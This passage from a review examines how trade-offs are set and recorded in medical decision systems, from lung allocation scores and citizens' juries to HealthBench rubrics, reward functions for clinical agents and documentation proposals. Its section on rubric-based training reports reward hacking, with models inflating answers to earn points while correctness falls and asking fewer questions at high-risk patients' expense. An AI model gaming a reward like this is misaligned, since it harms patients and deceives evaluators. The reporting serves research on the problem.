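A patient expected to survive the whole year gets 0 points, and one close to death gets nearly 25. A patient expected to survive about 182 days, half the year, gets only about 4. The designers of this curve chose to concentrate priority on the very sickest patients, a decision that the 25% weight doesn't show.

### What happened next

The network first corrected the policy in September 2023, within seven months, because the new score put patients with blood type O at a disadvantage. These patients can receive lungs only from type O donors. The simulations had predicted that they would get transplants faster than before. The network was planning a further change in 2025.

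*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review of early studies, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list after the change, with no drop in short-term survival after a transplant. Access seems to have improved for women and short patients, though not enough for type O patients or those whose immune systems would reject most donors' organs. The studies compare periods before and after the change, so other changes in transplant care may explain part of the improvement.

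Lungs also travelled further, and the organisations placing them skipped patients on the list more often, placing about 15% of lungs out of sequence in 2024. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, linked the increase to the new score and pressed for a change. On November 17, 2025, the lung committee considered giving more weight to efficiency. Members worried about children and short patients, and one pointed out that compliance had improved over the previous two months without any change to the score (OPTN, 2025).

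All 12 members who voted recommended leaving the score alone while they monitored the trend. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if they had to. Nine picked an efficiency weight of 15%, and three abstained. Three days later, the Board adopted that option as an emergency measure, which the committee had no power to veto.

Anyone who saw only the increase from 10% to 15% would miss most of the change, because the Board also adopted a steeper scale for distance. According to the formulas HRSA published, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor used to get about 1.3 points fewer than one at 400 miles, and now gets 9 fewer. To make up for the extra distance, the farther patient used to need about three more months of expected survival after a transplant, and now needs nearly two more years.

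The new weights took effect in May 2026, and the public comment period ran until July 3. In *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026), the Lung Transplant Foundation objects that the Board consulted the public too late and overrode its own experts. The American Society of Transplantation, in a comment on HRSA's website, supported the aim of reducing out-of-sequence placements but noted that the proposal gave little information about how much the 2023 score had contributed to them. The simulations had predicted slightly more deaths on the waiting list, a difference within the margin of error. The emergency measure expires after 12 months unless the Board adopts or replaces it.

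### Citizens' juries

Eight minutes is a short time to think about who should get a lung, whereas a citizens' jury gives a small group several days to hear from experts, question them and discuss the issue before voting. Organisers usually select jurors to resemble the population in characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity.

In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), van der Veer, Riste and colleagues describe two British juries of 18 people that each met for five days. The jurors compared three imaginary AI systems. The most accurate gave no explanation for its decisions, the least accurate explained itself fully, and the third was in between. The jurors voted on which they would prefer in four situations. The two medical situations were diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients.

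In the medical cases, most jurors chose accuracy over explanation. In decisions about screening job applicants or sending offenders to a rehabilitation programme, they gave explanation at least as much weight. Jurors who favoured accuracy mentioned the harm that a wrong medical decision could do. Those who favoured explanations thought that a rejected applicant could learn from them and that people could use them to detect bias.

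The juries are evidence against the assumption, common among professionals, that patients want explanations above all. But the organisers had fixed the trade-off between accuracy and explanation in advance, and in practice a simple model is sometimes as accurate as an opaque one. The jurors could also only indicate how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation by choosing among the three systems.

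In 2023, an Australian jury considered the broader question of when health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) reports that the jury's 30 members made 15 recommendations, including on fairness, patients' choices and evaluation. A health service can use recommendations like these to decide what to consider, but a developer would still have to find the numerical weights.

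More recent efforts have mostly collected opinions without this kind of discussion. Townsend and colleagues used interviews and questionnaires in late 2024, so their 20 participants never had to answer someone who disagreed. Individuals and organisations commented separately on the lung score in 2026. The Lung Transplant Foundation offered a template letter that people could submit in under 60 seconds, and several published comments are nearly identical. The number of letters mainly reflects how well the foundation organised its supporters, although the writers may well have been sincere.

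### A test for a fair process

People who disagree about who should get a lung may still agree on what a fair way to decide would look like. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin built a theory on this hope in the late 1990s, when American insurers were refusing to pay for some treatments. They called it accountability for reasonableness. It has four conditions:

- Publicity: the decision and the reasons for it are open to everyone.
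- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources.
- Revision and appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers can change it in response to new evidence.
- Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the decision-makers meet the other three conditions.

The 2023 lung score does well on this test. The network published the formula and its reasons, and invited comments before the Board voted. The goals in the score correspond to requirements in federal law and regulations. Hospitals can ask a review board to make an exception for a particular patient. The blood-type correction shows that the network could act on new evidence, and a federal rule requires it to review its policies periodically.

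The 2025 change does worse. Getting lungs to patients quickly and in the right order is a relevant reason, and the expiry date allows for revision. But the Board asked for comments only after the weights had changed. Almost six months passed between the vote and the change, so it is hard to argue that there was no time to ask first. HRSA is also an awkward enforcer because it had argued for the change itself.

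Commercial systems often fail to meet the first condition. Most patients couldn't challenge the care-programme software's use of cost because they had no way to know about it.

Critics of the theory object that "fair-minded" is too vague. In the liver dispute, some people think a patient's heavy drinking is relevant, while others think it is prejudiced to consider it, and each side may think the other isn't being fair-minded. A fair process can also produce a bad result. If a health system gave no weight to pain, published its reasons and heard appeals, it might meet all four conditions and still leave patients suffering needlessly. Daniels and Sabin's test is therefore more useful for exposing an illegitimate decision than for showing that the weights are right.

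### Objections to participation

A common complaint is that consultation is often token. In 1969, the planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation on a ladder and classed consultation as tokenism, because officials can listen and then do as they like. One test is whether the consultation changed anything. In the 2020 lung exercise, every group gave survival after a transplant more weight than the old rules did, and several people commented that one year was too short a period to consider. The final score gave post-transplant survival more weight and used a five-year period. The simulations also influenced the weights, so public input was not the only cause, but on this point the result is closer to the public's views than to the committee's first answers.

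Unrepresentative participants are a harder problem. Many of the patients in the lung exercise lived near Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. Two-thirds were transplant recipients or their relatives, and only 17%, or about ten people, were waiting for lungs or related to someone who was. Patients who had died on the waiting list couldn't take part, which may have lowered the weight on urgency. A larger sample wouldn't necessarily help. In 2022, the network drew 431 people to a similar exercise for kidneys, but they were still volunteers from the transplant community (OPTN, 2022).

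Citizens' juries reduce this bias by selecting their members, but 18 people can't reflect every view in a country, and people with jobs or sick relatives may be unable to spare five days. Organisers can pay jurors, cover the cost of care, and run several juries to see whether they reach the same conclusion. A small, selected group is probably a better guide to what people would think after learning about the issue, while a large survey is a better guide to what they think now. The choice depends on whether officials want a considered judgement or evidence that the public will accept the result.

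Some doctors and engineers object that lay people shouldn't have to settle technical questions. Few members of the public can say how fast the risk of death rises as a patient's lungs fail. The network tried to respect this limit, and UNOS, which ran the process, wanted a model that would separate clinical decisions from ethical ones. The committee used clinical data to design the scale for each goal and asked the public only how much the goals mattered.

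That division is sensible, but it isn't clear-cut. The urgency curve and the new distance scale look technical, but both changed who gets lungs. If experts alone choose the scales, they can undo much of what the public decided about the weights, perhaps without noticing.

Experts could instead show people the consequences and ask which they prefer. The committee had software that showed how changing the weights would reorder the patients on the list, and simulations of how many people would die. The 196 participants gave their answers before those simulations existed. A jury could compare the results of several versions, including 260 deaths on the waiting list under one and 231 under another, and hear who would gain from the difference. Jurors wouldn't need to understand the formula to say which result they could defend to a patient still waiting.

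## How are trade-offs set in medical language models?

A language model that answers medical questions has no short table of weights that a jury could examine, as the lung score does. Its answers still involve trade-offs, for example between warning a patient about a rare danger and frightening her needlessly. Raters, developers, doctors and the companies that use the model all influence these trade-offs, often without choosing numerical weights.

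### Rankings, rules and instructions

One way to train a language model is to use a reward model, which learns to score answers from raters' rankings. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 40 screened contractors recruited through crowd-sourcing websites. Suppose most raters prefer a long answer about headaches that mentions brain tumours to a short one that recommends rest. The reward model learns to score the long answer higher, but the rankings don't record whether the raters liked its caution, detail or tone. It may then reward length in answers to other questions, even when a short answer would be better.

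Developers also write rules. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges answers against a written list of principles. People can read and criticise a published rule, which they can't do with a rater's unstated reasons. But rules seldom settle how much one goal counts against another. A model told to be helpful and avoid harm still needs some cut-off for how likely a heart attack must be before it tells someone with indigestion to go to hospital.

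After training, whoever deploys the model can add instructions that patients and doctors never see. These instructions can change its answers considerably, as researchers showed in 2024 when they gave GPT-4 the facts about the 14-year-old boy with the borderline growth hormone result in three separate sessions, with a different role each time. As a children's hormone specialist asking an insurer for approval, it strongly recommended treatment. As the insurer's representative replying to the doctor, it refused to pay. As parents discouraging their son from treatment, it wrote him an affectionate letter about accepting his height.

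Two of the three prompts specified the conclusion, so those letters mainly show that GPT-4 could follow instructions. The insurer's prompt is more revealing because it asked only for a reply. The boy's bone age was about a year ahead of his actual age, which GPT-4 presented as a reason to hurry in the doctor's letter and as a sign of normal growth in the insurer's. Someone who saw only one letter could check the fact without noticing that the instructions had influenced how GPT-4 presented it.

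In Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions — But For Whom?* (2025), researcher Isaac Kohane estimates that a 3% fall in insurers' approval rates could redirect billions of dollars. An insurer that used a language model for approvals could shift its decisions by editing a few sentences, without retraining the model.

### HealthBench as a reward function

Rubric rewards make some of the weights visible again. The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025 to test how well models handle conversations about health. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a British government version of the test, reports that 262 doctors with experience in 60 countries helped OpenAI develop the original. The test has 5,000 conversations, each with its own criteria, for a total of more than 48,000 criteria.

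A criterion carries up to 10 points if it describes something an answer should do, and down to −10 if it describes something to avoid. A second language model, the judge, checks the answer against each criterion. The score is

(points for all criteria met) / (total of the positive points)

OpenAI designed HealthBench as a test, but researchers can turn it into a training reward with few changes. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) uses HealthBench's formula, and *MetaRubric* (2026) starts from its criteria and points. During training, the model typically writes several answers to each question, and the training program makes answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely, so each point value acts as a trade-off weight.

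Inspect Evals illustrates the scoring with a 45-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes, is afraid of needles and wants to know about insulin. The table below applies its sample rubric to three invented answers.

| Criterion | Points | Thorough and accurate | Thorough, with an invented fact | Short and accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains how to monitor safety | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
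| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Tells her to ask a doctor about doses | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 22/22 = 1.00 | 14/22 = 0.64 | 9/22 = 0.41 |

The answer with an invented fact scores well above the short answer, though the patient might be safer with the short one. An answer loses 8 points for inventing a fact, only one more than for leaving out how to monitor safety.

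The points also imply how sure a model should be before it adds something. Suppose it could add advice on monitoring, which earns 7 points if the advice is right. If the advice is wrong, suppose the judge gives no credit for it and counts it as an invention, which costs 8. With a probability p of being right, adding the advice raises the expected score when

7p − 8(1 − p) > 0

which means that p is above 8/15, or about 53%. This is the same calculation as for the biopsy threshold. Many doctors would want to be much surer before they told someone how to avoid dangerously low blood sugar. The threshold also falls to zero if the answer already contains an invention, because an answer either meets the criterion or doesn't, and a second invention costs nothing extra. It is zero, too, whenever the rubric has no penalty for the mistake in question.

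A model can earn points on HealthBench for caution when it adds a warning or suggests seeing a doctor, but seldom when it leaves out a claim that may be wrong. According to Inspect Evals, 39% of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy and 8% the quality of communication. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, and about 30% of the criteria it used described content to avoid.

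Doctors working without AI scored 0.13 on HealthBench, while OpenAI's models from April 2025 scored 0.49. Doctors may score lower partly because they write less. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models' answers typically ran to between 200 and 500. A short answer may omit something important, but a worried patient is more likely to read all of it. HealthBench gives many more points for completeness than for brevity.

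### Did the doctors agree?

Some of HealthBench's criteria describe 34 behaviours that its doctors broadly agreed were important, such as clearly telling someone to seek emergency care. Doctors still often disagree about whether an answer meets these criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors, usually with two doctors judging each case. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases overall, 25.8% for criteria about emergency referrals and 30.0% for criteria about asking for missing information.

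Differences in strictness between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Better-written test cases could therefore remove a small part of the disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas studied whether answers met the criteria, so their work leaves open whether doctors agree on how many points each criterion should carry. Two doctors might agree that an answer frightened a patient needlessly, but one might deduct 2 points for it and the other 8. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for prioritizing one element over another, and it derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines. This makes it easier to check why a criterion is included, but guideline writers also make trade-offs,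 which a developer adopts by copying their recommendations.

In *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026), Kaul and Khurshid argue that developers should train and test models on real patients' outcomes and rely less on opinions and guidelines. Such data could help show how many lives a model saves by sending more people with chest pain to hospital, but not how many needless trips are acceptable for each life saved. Doctors chose HealthBench's point values, and the patients sent to hospital might choose different ones.

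### Newer benchmarks

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to questions from clinicians. *MDIA* (2026) reports that the company selected the test's 525 cases from 15,079 conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0 out of 100 at launch, while doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. OpenAI built the test and ran it on its own product, a conflict of interest that *MDIA* warns about.

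*InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the new test also adjusts scores for answer length. The size of that adjustment sets the trade-off between completeness and the reader's time. Unlike the points for individual criteria, the adjustment is a single rule that people can debate and change.

*WHBench* also makes its weights easier to inspect by using the same 23 criteria for every question. Its points reflect clinical severity, with 6 for the main clinical conclusion and 3 for avoiding bias. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 2,500 cases, sets thresholds for how many criteria an answer must meet rather than relying on a simple sum, so that a model is less able to offset a serious omission with easy points elsewhere.

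### What models learn from rubrics

Writing criteria for thousands of conversations is expensive, so *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) trained models with a reusable set instead. On several healthcare benchmarks, these models performed about as well as models trained with criteria that people had written for each question, although a higher rubric score doesn't always mean a better answer.

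In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 12,519 medical questions. Three stronger models then compared its answers from before and after training. When these judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

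Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the way points are distributed is partly responsible. In their rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% went to correctness or to avoiding unwanted content. HealthBench has a milder imbalance, with shares of 76.1% and 22.5%.

The judge's quality also matters. When a weaker model was the judge during training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. But the comparison of answers before and after training used the run with the better judge, so a good judge can't make up for what the rubric omits.

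*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines whether the fault lies in the criteria or in adding them up. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with rubrics from another collection, then had an AI judge score it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The "coverage" score uses the criteria specific to each conversation, and the "appropriateness" score uses the 34 agreed behaviours.

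| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten, with a condition that voids each one | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Adding up the points taught the model to write answers four times as long, in which the important advice was often hard to find. A developer who looked only at coverage would conclude that the model had improved. Its reply to a parent who wrote that their baby had a fever was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the agreed criteria for that case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be lost in a wordy answer.

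The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Mentioning an extra medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore increase its reward by replacing the most important advice with a medical item it doesn't analyse.

Grouping makes this harder because an answer has to meet every criterion in a group to earn any of the group's points. Suppose a model tells parents to seek urgent care in 30% of the cases that need it and tells them to offer fluids in 90%. Each criterion is worth 5 points. If the points add up, improving either rate by 10 percentage points adds 0.5 points on average. If the two criteria form one group worth 10 points, and the model meets each independently of the other, the expected reward is

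10 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 2.7

Raising the rate for urgent care to 40% increases this to 3.6, while raising the rate for fluids to 100% increases it only to 3.0. The model now gains three times as much from improving the advice it usually misses.

Grouping is also a value judgement. An answer that correctly tells the parents to go to hospital but omits the fluids gets no points for the group, which few parents would think fair. Grouping also didn't fully solve the problem, since even the best version scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. The researchers point out that points still add up across groups, so longer answers are still rewarded.

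A simpler method did better on this measure. Training the model to imitate prepared answers, without any reward, raised its appropriateness score to 66.3 but lowered its score on a medical exam from 65.2 to 59.5. Larger models may respond differently to all of these methods, and doctors didn't grade the answers.

### How many questions should a model ask?

Before recommending anything, a doctor usually asks questions, and a model can learn to do so too. Each question can improve the decision but takes time. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, put this trade-off into a reward function for simulated patients:

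reward = U − 0.03 × (number of questions)

U is the utility of the model's final action, given the patient's true condition. If that utility is 0.90 and the model asked three questions, the reward is 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81. Another question is worthwhile only if it is expected to raise the utility by more than 0.03.

Murphy and Saenz set the utilities by hand, with one number for each combination of action and condition. Clinical experts have not validated these numbers, and Murphy and Saenz don't present them as estimates of real outcomes. Because they used simulated patients, they could calculate the best possible strategy under the reward and compare the model with it. For patients with chest or abdominal pain, that strategy asks about 3.9 questions.

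They trained MedGemma, a small medical model from Google, in several ways and tested it on 60 new cases. The table shows the results for chest and abdominal pain, scored with the original reward.

| Training | Questions asked | Average reward | Average reward, high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.251 | 0.160 |
| Original reward only | 1.8 | 0.285 | 0.098 |
| Bonus for informative questions | 2.1 | 0.313 | 0.157 |
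| Separate training for asking and acting | 5.0 | 0.304 | 0.158 |

With the original reward alone, the model asked fewer questions and did worse for the high-risk patients, but its average improved. There were only two high-risk patients, so the last column is an illustration rather than a reliable estimate. It shows how an average can hide a serious failure. A drop of 0.062 for 2 of 60 patients lowers the overall average by only 0.002, and asking 5 of the other patients one fewer question each more than offsets this drop.

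The best strategy under the same 0.03 question penalty asks twice as many questions as the model does, so the penalty isn't the main reason the model asks so few. Learning to ask fewer questions seems to have been easier for the model than learning which ones to ask. Something similar happened with requests for repeat prescriptions, where a model that had learned from examples to ask an average of 2.8 questions asked only 1.3 after training with the original reward. Its average reward rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but its average for the seven high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032.

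The bonus rewards the model for reducing uncertainty about the patient's condition. Another weight sets the size of the bonus, and Murphy and Saenz varied it in a task about doses of a blood thinner. In that task, a useful question reduced uncertainty by about 0.33 units. The net immediate reward for asking it is this reduction multiplied by the weight, minus a penalty of 0.03.

| Weight on the bonus | Net payment for a useful question | Questions asked |
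|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.03 | 1.4 |
| 0.03 | −0.02 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | +0.003 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | +0.036 | 4.1 |

The best strategy was to ask about three questions, so a weight of 0.1 came closest. At 0.2, the model could increase its reward by asking a question even if no answer would change the dose. The bonus also doesn't meet the condition for harmless reward shaping, because its total depends on how uncertain the model still is at the end. Murphy and Saenz trained the model only once at each weight, so the exact numbers could easily change.

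Training the model separately to ask and to act had the opposite drawback, because the model then asked more questions than the best strategy, including of patients with nothing seriously wrong. A clinic that greatly fears missing an emergency might accept the extra questions, but it should then also give missed emergencies a lower utility.

### Do models act on a patient's preferences?

A patient or her doctor can also tell a model what the patient values. *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, by the physician Sanjay Basu, tests whether this changes the model's recommendation. Basu gave four models two cases, one about a patient having chemotherapy and one about a patient with chest discomfort. Each case had 13 versions. One stated no preference, and each of the other 12 added a sentence stating one, such as a wish to put quality of life ahead of length of life. The 12 preferences formed six pairs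 of opposites, which also covered risk, cost and the burden of treatment.

Each model rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how aggressive its recommendation was. Basu's sensitivity index is the average change in this rating from the version without a preference, divided by 4, the largest possible change. For the eight preferences with a clear expected direction, he also checked whether the rating moved that way.

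| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Sensitivity index | Moved as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 63% |

An index of 0.27 means an average change of about 1.1 points, and 0.13 means about half a point. Without a stated preference, GPT-5.2 and Claude were 1.5 points apart, so a hospital's choice between them could matter more than what the patient said. Yet whenever Basu stated a preference, all four models reported taking it into account.

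A low index isn't always a fault, though ratings that move in the wrong direction are harder to excuse. A patient who wants to make her own decisions hasn't asked for more or less aggressive treatment, and preferences of this kind changed the ratings least (0.09), while preferences about risk changed them most (0.31). If one treatment is clearly best on every count, a good model's ratings shouldn't change at all.

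The study is very small, with two cases, 104 answers and one run of each version. The models rated their own recommendations on a scale that no clinician had checked. Basu treats it as a pilot for labels that would disclose a model's values, and plans to use 20 to 30 cases and independent clinicians. The models are also no longer new, since OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.4 by April 2026.

Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to respond better, using only the chest discomfort case. The two most successful raised the number of expected movements from four to five out of eight. One made the model score each treatment against several criteria, and the other made it disclose its default values. Telling it to list the patient's values before reasoning slightly reduced its sensitivity.

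Kohane tested more cases, but they involved choices between patients rather than one patient's preferences. Harvard Magazine reports that he took 200 pairs from 1,000 simulated patients, decided which patient in each pair should come first, and gave GPT-4, Gemini and Claude the same choices. The models agreed with him less often when both patients urgently needed care, and GPT-4 sometimes contradicted itself. When he supplied examples of his decisions, GPT-4 agreed with him more, while Claude agreed with him less. One doctor's judgements are a narrow standard, and Kohane's Human Values Project aims to compare models with decisions made in places such as rural India and cities in China and the United States.

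Until larger tests are available, a doctor shouldn't rely on a model's statement that its recommendation accounts for her patient's wishes. She can enter the case again with the patient's preference reversed and see whether the recommendation changes.

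## What should be recorded about the objective?

A doctor can check whether a model responds to her patient's wishes by entering the same case twice with different wishes, but she can't test every system and every trade-off this way. Developers could save her much of the work by recording what they built a system to pursue, and independent testers could measure how it behaves. Most existing documentation covers accuracy much better than trade-offs.

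### Model cards and reporting guidelines

The best-known form is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. In a page or two, developers describe what a model is for, what data they used and how accurate the model is for different groups. They also give any decision threshold and their reasons for it. This works well for the biopsy example, where the threshold expresses the whole trade-off. But the developers of a sepsis system could fill in every section without mentioning how their reward weighs lactate against organ failure.

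Medical researchers also have reporting checklists, such as TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024 for models that predict a disease or an outcome. Researchers who follow it define the outcome and the time horizon and explain why they chose that outcome. In a paper on the care-programme software, they would have had to explain why it predicted cost. They also explain any thresholds and state whether and how they involved patients. The checklist has no item on how to weigh several outcomes against each other, because a prediction model usually has only one.

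DECIDE-AI, by Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), covers the first small studies in which doctors use a system with real patients. Researchers who follow it report how often the doctors agreed with the system, why they departed from its advice and what went wrong. These reports can expose a bad weight indirectly. For example, if doctors keep rejecting advice to give vasopressin because of its side effects, the designers may have left those side effects out of the reward.

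### Reward Reports

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document about the objective itself. It has six parts.

| Part | What the designers record |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and the dates when this reward function is in use |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, each measure in the reward and its origin, measures they monitor but don't reward, and known ways of gaming the reward |
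| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over, who else has a stake, and how people can contest a decision |
| Implementation | How they measure each term, and how they decided to scale the terms against each other |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after launch, including how the system behaves under other specifications |
| Maintenance | When they will update the report, what would trigger an earlier update, and a log of changes |

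The question about scaling would draw attention to the weights. The OVISS researchers, for example, would have had to explain why a lower SOFA score earned three times as many points as lower lactate. However, this is one question within one of 26 items, and a team could answer it with "by trial and error".

Gilbert and colleagues see the log of changes as the main difference from other documents. A model card describes a model at one moment, but a system can change the conditions in which it works. Suppose doctors start giving vasopressin early because a system recommends it. A few years later, the hospital's recent records will include few patients who received it late, so a system retrained on those records will have little evidence about the effects of waiting. Designers should therefore decide in advance what would trigger a new review, such as a safety measure passing a limit or a request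 from a group with the power to demand an audit.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) presents the reports as a complement to model cards and to datasheets, which describe training data. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) argues that the approach also suits systems that don't use reinforcement learning, since their designers set goals too. A Reward Report on the British liver score could have recorded the patient group's objection to the five-year limit in 2015 and set a date for reconsidering it. Gilbert and colleagues' examples are a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic system, so they don't show how well the reports work in a hospital.

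### An evidence card for treatment systems

Zhao's evidence card is a form designed specifically for healthcare. It records what a team has established on each of the six rungs of his evidence ladder, which run from formulating the problem to monitoring a system in use. On the first rung, the team documents who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules nothing may override.

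The card lists every component of the reward, with its scale, its timing and the people who helped select it. If the team uses a proxy, the card also gives the evidence that improving the proxy helps patients. The team must vary the important weights or the time horizon at least once and report what happens. If people disagree about a trade-off, Zhao prefers a Pareto front to a single total.

Zhao also wants teams to describe the policies they rejected and the conditions in which the chosen policy would become unacceptable. A reader who sees only the final weights can't tell whether the team tried one reward function or a hundred. Rhee's stroke study showed how misleading a result can be when it is picked from many.

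The table shows what each document explicitly covers.

| Document | Reasons for the chosen outcome | Weights between goals | Who chose them | Results with other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Partly | Threshold only | No | No |
| TRIPOD+AI | Yes | Threshold only | Patient involvement only | No |
| DECIDE-AI | Partly | No | No | No |
| Reward Report | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Evidence card | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

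The evidence card is the most complete of the five documents, but it is a proposal in a review article, and Zhao reports no trials of it. All five also rely on developers or researchers to describe their own work.

### A label for values

Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, want to test systems from outside and publish the results on a Values In the Model (VIM) label. Isaac Kohane led the work as part of a project on responsible healthcare AI, according to the University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*

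In one hypothetical case, a 60-year-old man has lower back pain. A system tuned by a hospital that is paid per procedure recommends a scan to rule out rare but serious causes. A system tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and suggests that physical therapy could speed recovery. A doctor could defend either recommendation on medical grounds, so neither would look like the result of a financial incentive.

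The label would come from a large library of vignettes, short cases that set values against each other. In one type of case, a patient prefers a treatment that is unlikely to work. In another, what a patient wants conflicts with public health. The process would have four steps:

1. Write the cases and check them with clinicians, patients, insurers, ethicists and others.
2. Ask people in each group what they would do, and record how their answers divide.
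3. Give the same cases to the AI system.
4. Report how closely the system's choices match those of each group.

A hospital might learn from the label that a model usually agrees with most insurers and disagrees with most patients. Developers would state on it whether they had deliberately trained or instructed the system to favour a particular outcome, such as more procedures. The label would also distinguish choices made on behalf of one patient from those that serve a business or save resources for others.

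One of their cases shows how hard such choices can be. A young woman is in hospital with heart complications of anorexia. She refuses supplements and hasn't eaten more in the past 24 hours, but her weight has been stable since admission. Should doctors insert a feeding tube against her will? Among the clinicians, 47% put the duty to protect her autonomy first and 53% the duty to prevent imminent harm. The researchers also tested 14 language models, and some answers supported forced treatment, while others supported deferring to the patient or watchful waiting, and some mentioned legal liability.

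A label that reported only agreement with clinicians would be nearly useless here. Suppose the percentages represent votes for and against the tube. A model that always chose the tube would agree with a randomly chosen clinician 53% of the time, and one that never did would agree 47% of the time. Their scores would be close even though they would treat the patient in opposite ways. The label would also have to show what the model chose and how the clinicians divided.

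*What Does the AI Doctor Value?* finds that leading models have a range of values similar to that among physicians, but that each model is nearly deterministic in its decisions. A patient who disagrees with one doctor can ask another, who may well disagree with the first. If every doctor in a hospital relied on the same model, a second opinion might add little. One advantage of this consistency is that treatment wouldn't depend on who was on duty.

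Vignettes with two or three possible answers can show which value a model favors, but not how much of one value it would trade for another. In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) instead had five commercial models compare the quality of blood sugar control in pairs of artificial profiles of patients with type 1 diabetes. With enough comparisons, researchers could estimate how many hours of high blood sugar a model treats as equal to one hour of low blood sugar.

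The labels are still mostly a plan. In March 2026, Basu wrote that no data existed to fill them in, and his pilot used only two cases. Developers may train future models on published vignettes, deliberately or not, so Goldberg and colleagues want to refresh the library periodically. They would also combine the label with logs of what systems do in real use. A hospital that changed a model's instructions would need to repeat the tests, because the old label would describe a different system.

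### Why record both intentions and behaviour?

A reward function alone is a poor guide to behaviour. In Murphy and Saenz's simulations of patients with chest and abdominal pain, the trained model asked fewer than half as many questions as the best strategy under the same reward. Someone who read only the reward would have expected a much more careful model, and an observer who didn't know the reward might have concluded that the designers strongly wanted to limit questions.

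If a system follows its stated weights and the results are unacceptable, somebody has to reconsider the weights. If it departs from them, the designers have to fix the training or the data. Changing the weights wouldn't be the right response to the sepsis programs that recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients, because nobody had intended that trade-off.

Behaviour alone can also leave the cause of a problem unclear. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the racial bias in the care-programme software to its prediction of cost because they had both its scores and the quantity it predicted. With only the scores, they might have found the bias without knowing what to change.

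### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring a record of the objective. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, developers of high-risk systems must document what they designed the system to optimise and how much its parameters matter. They must also explain their main design choices, describe the system's accuracy for particular groups, justify their performance measures and record later changes.

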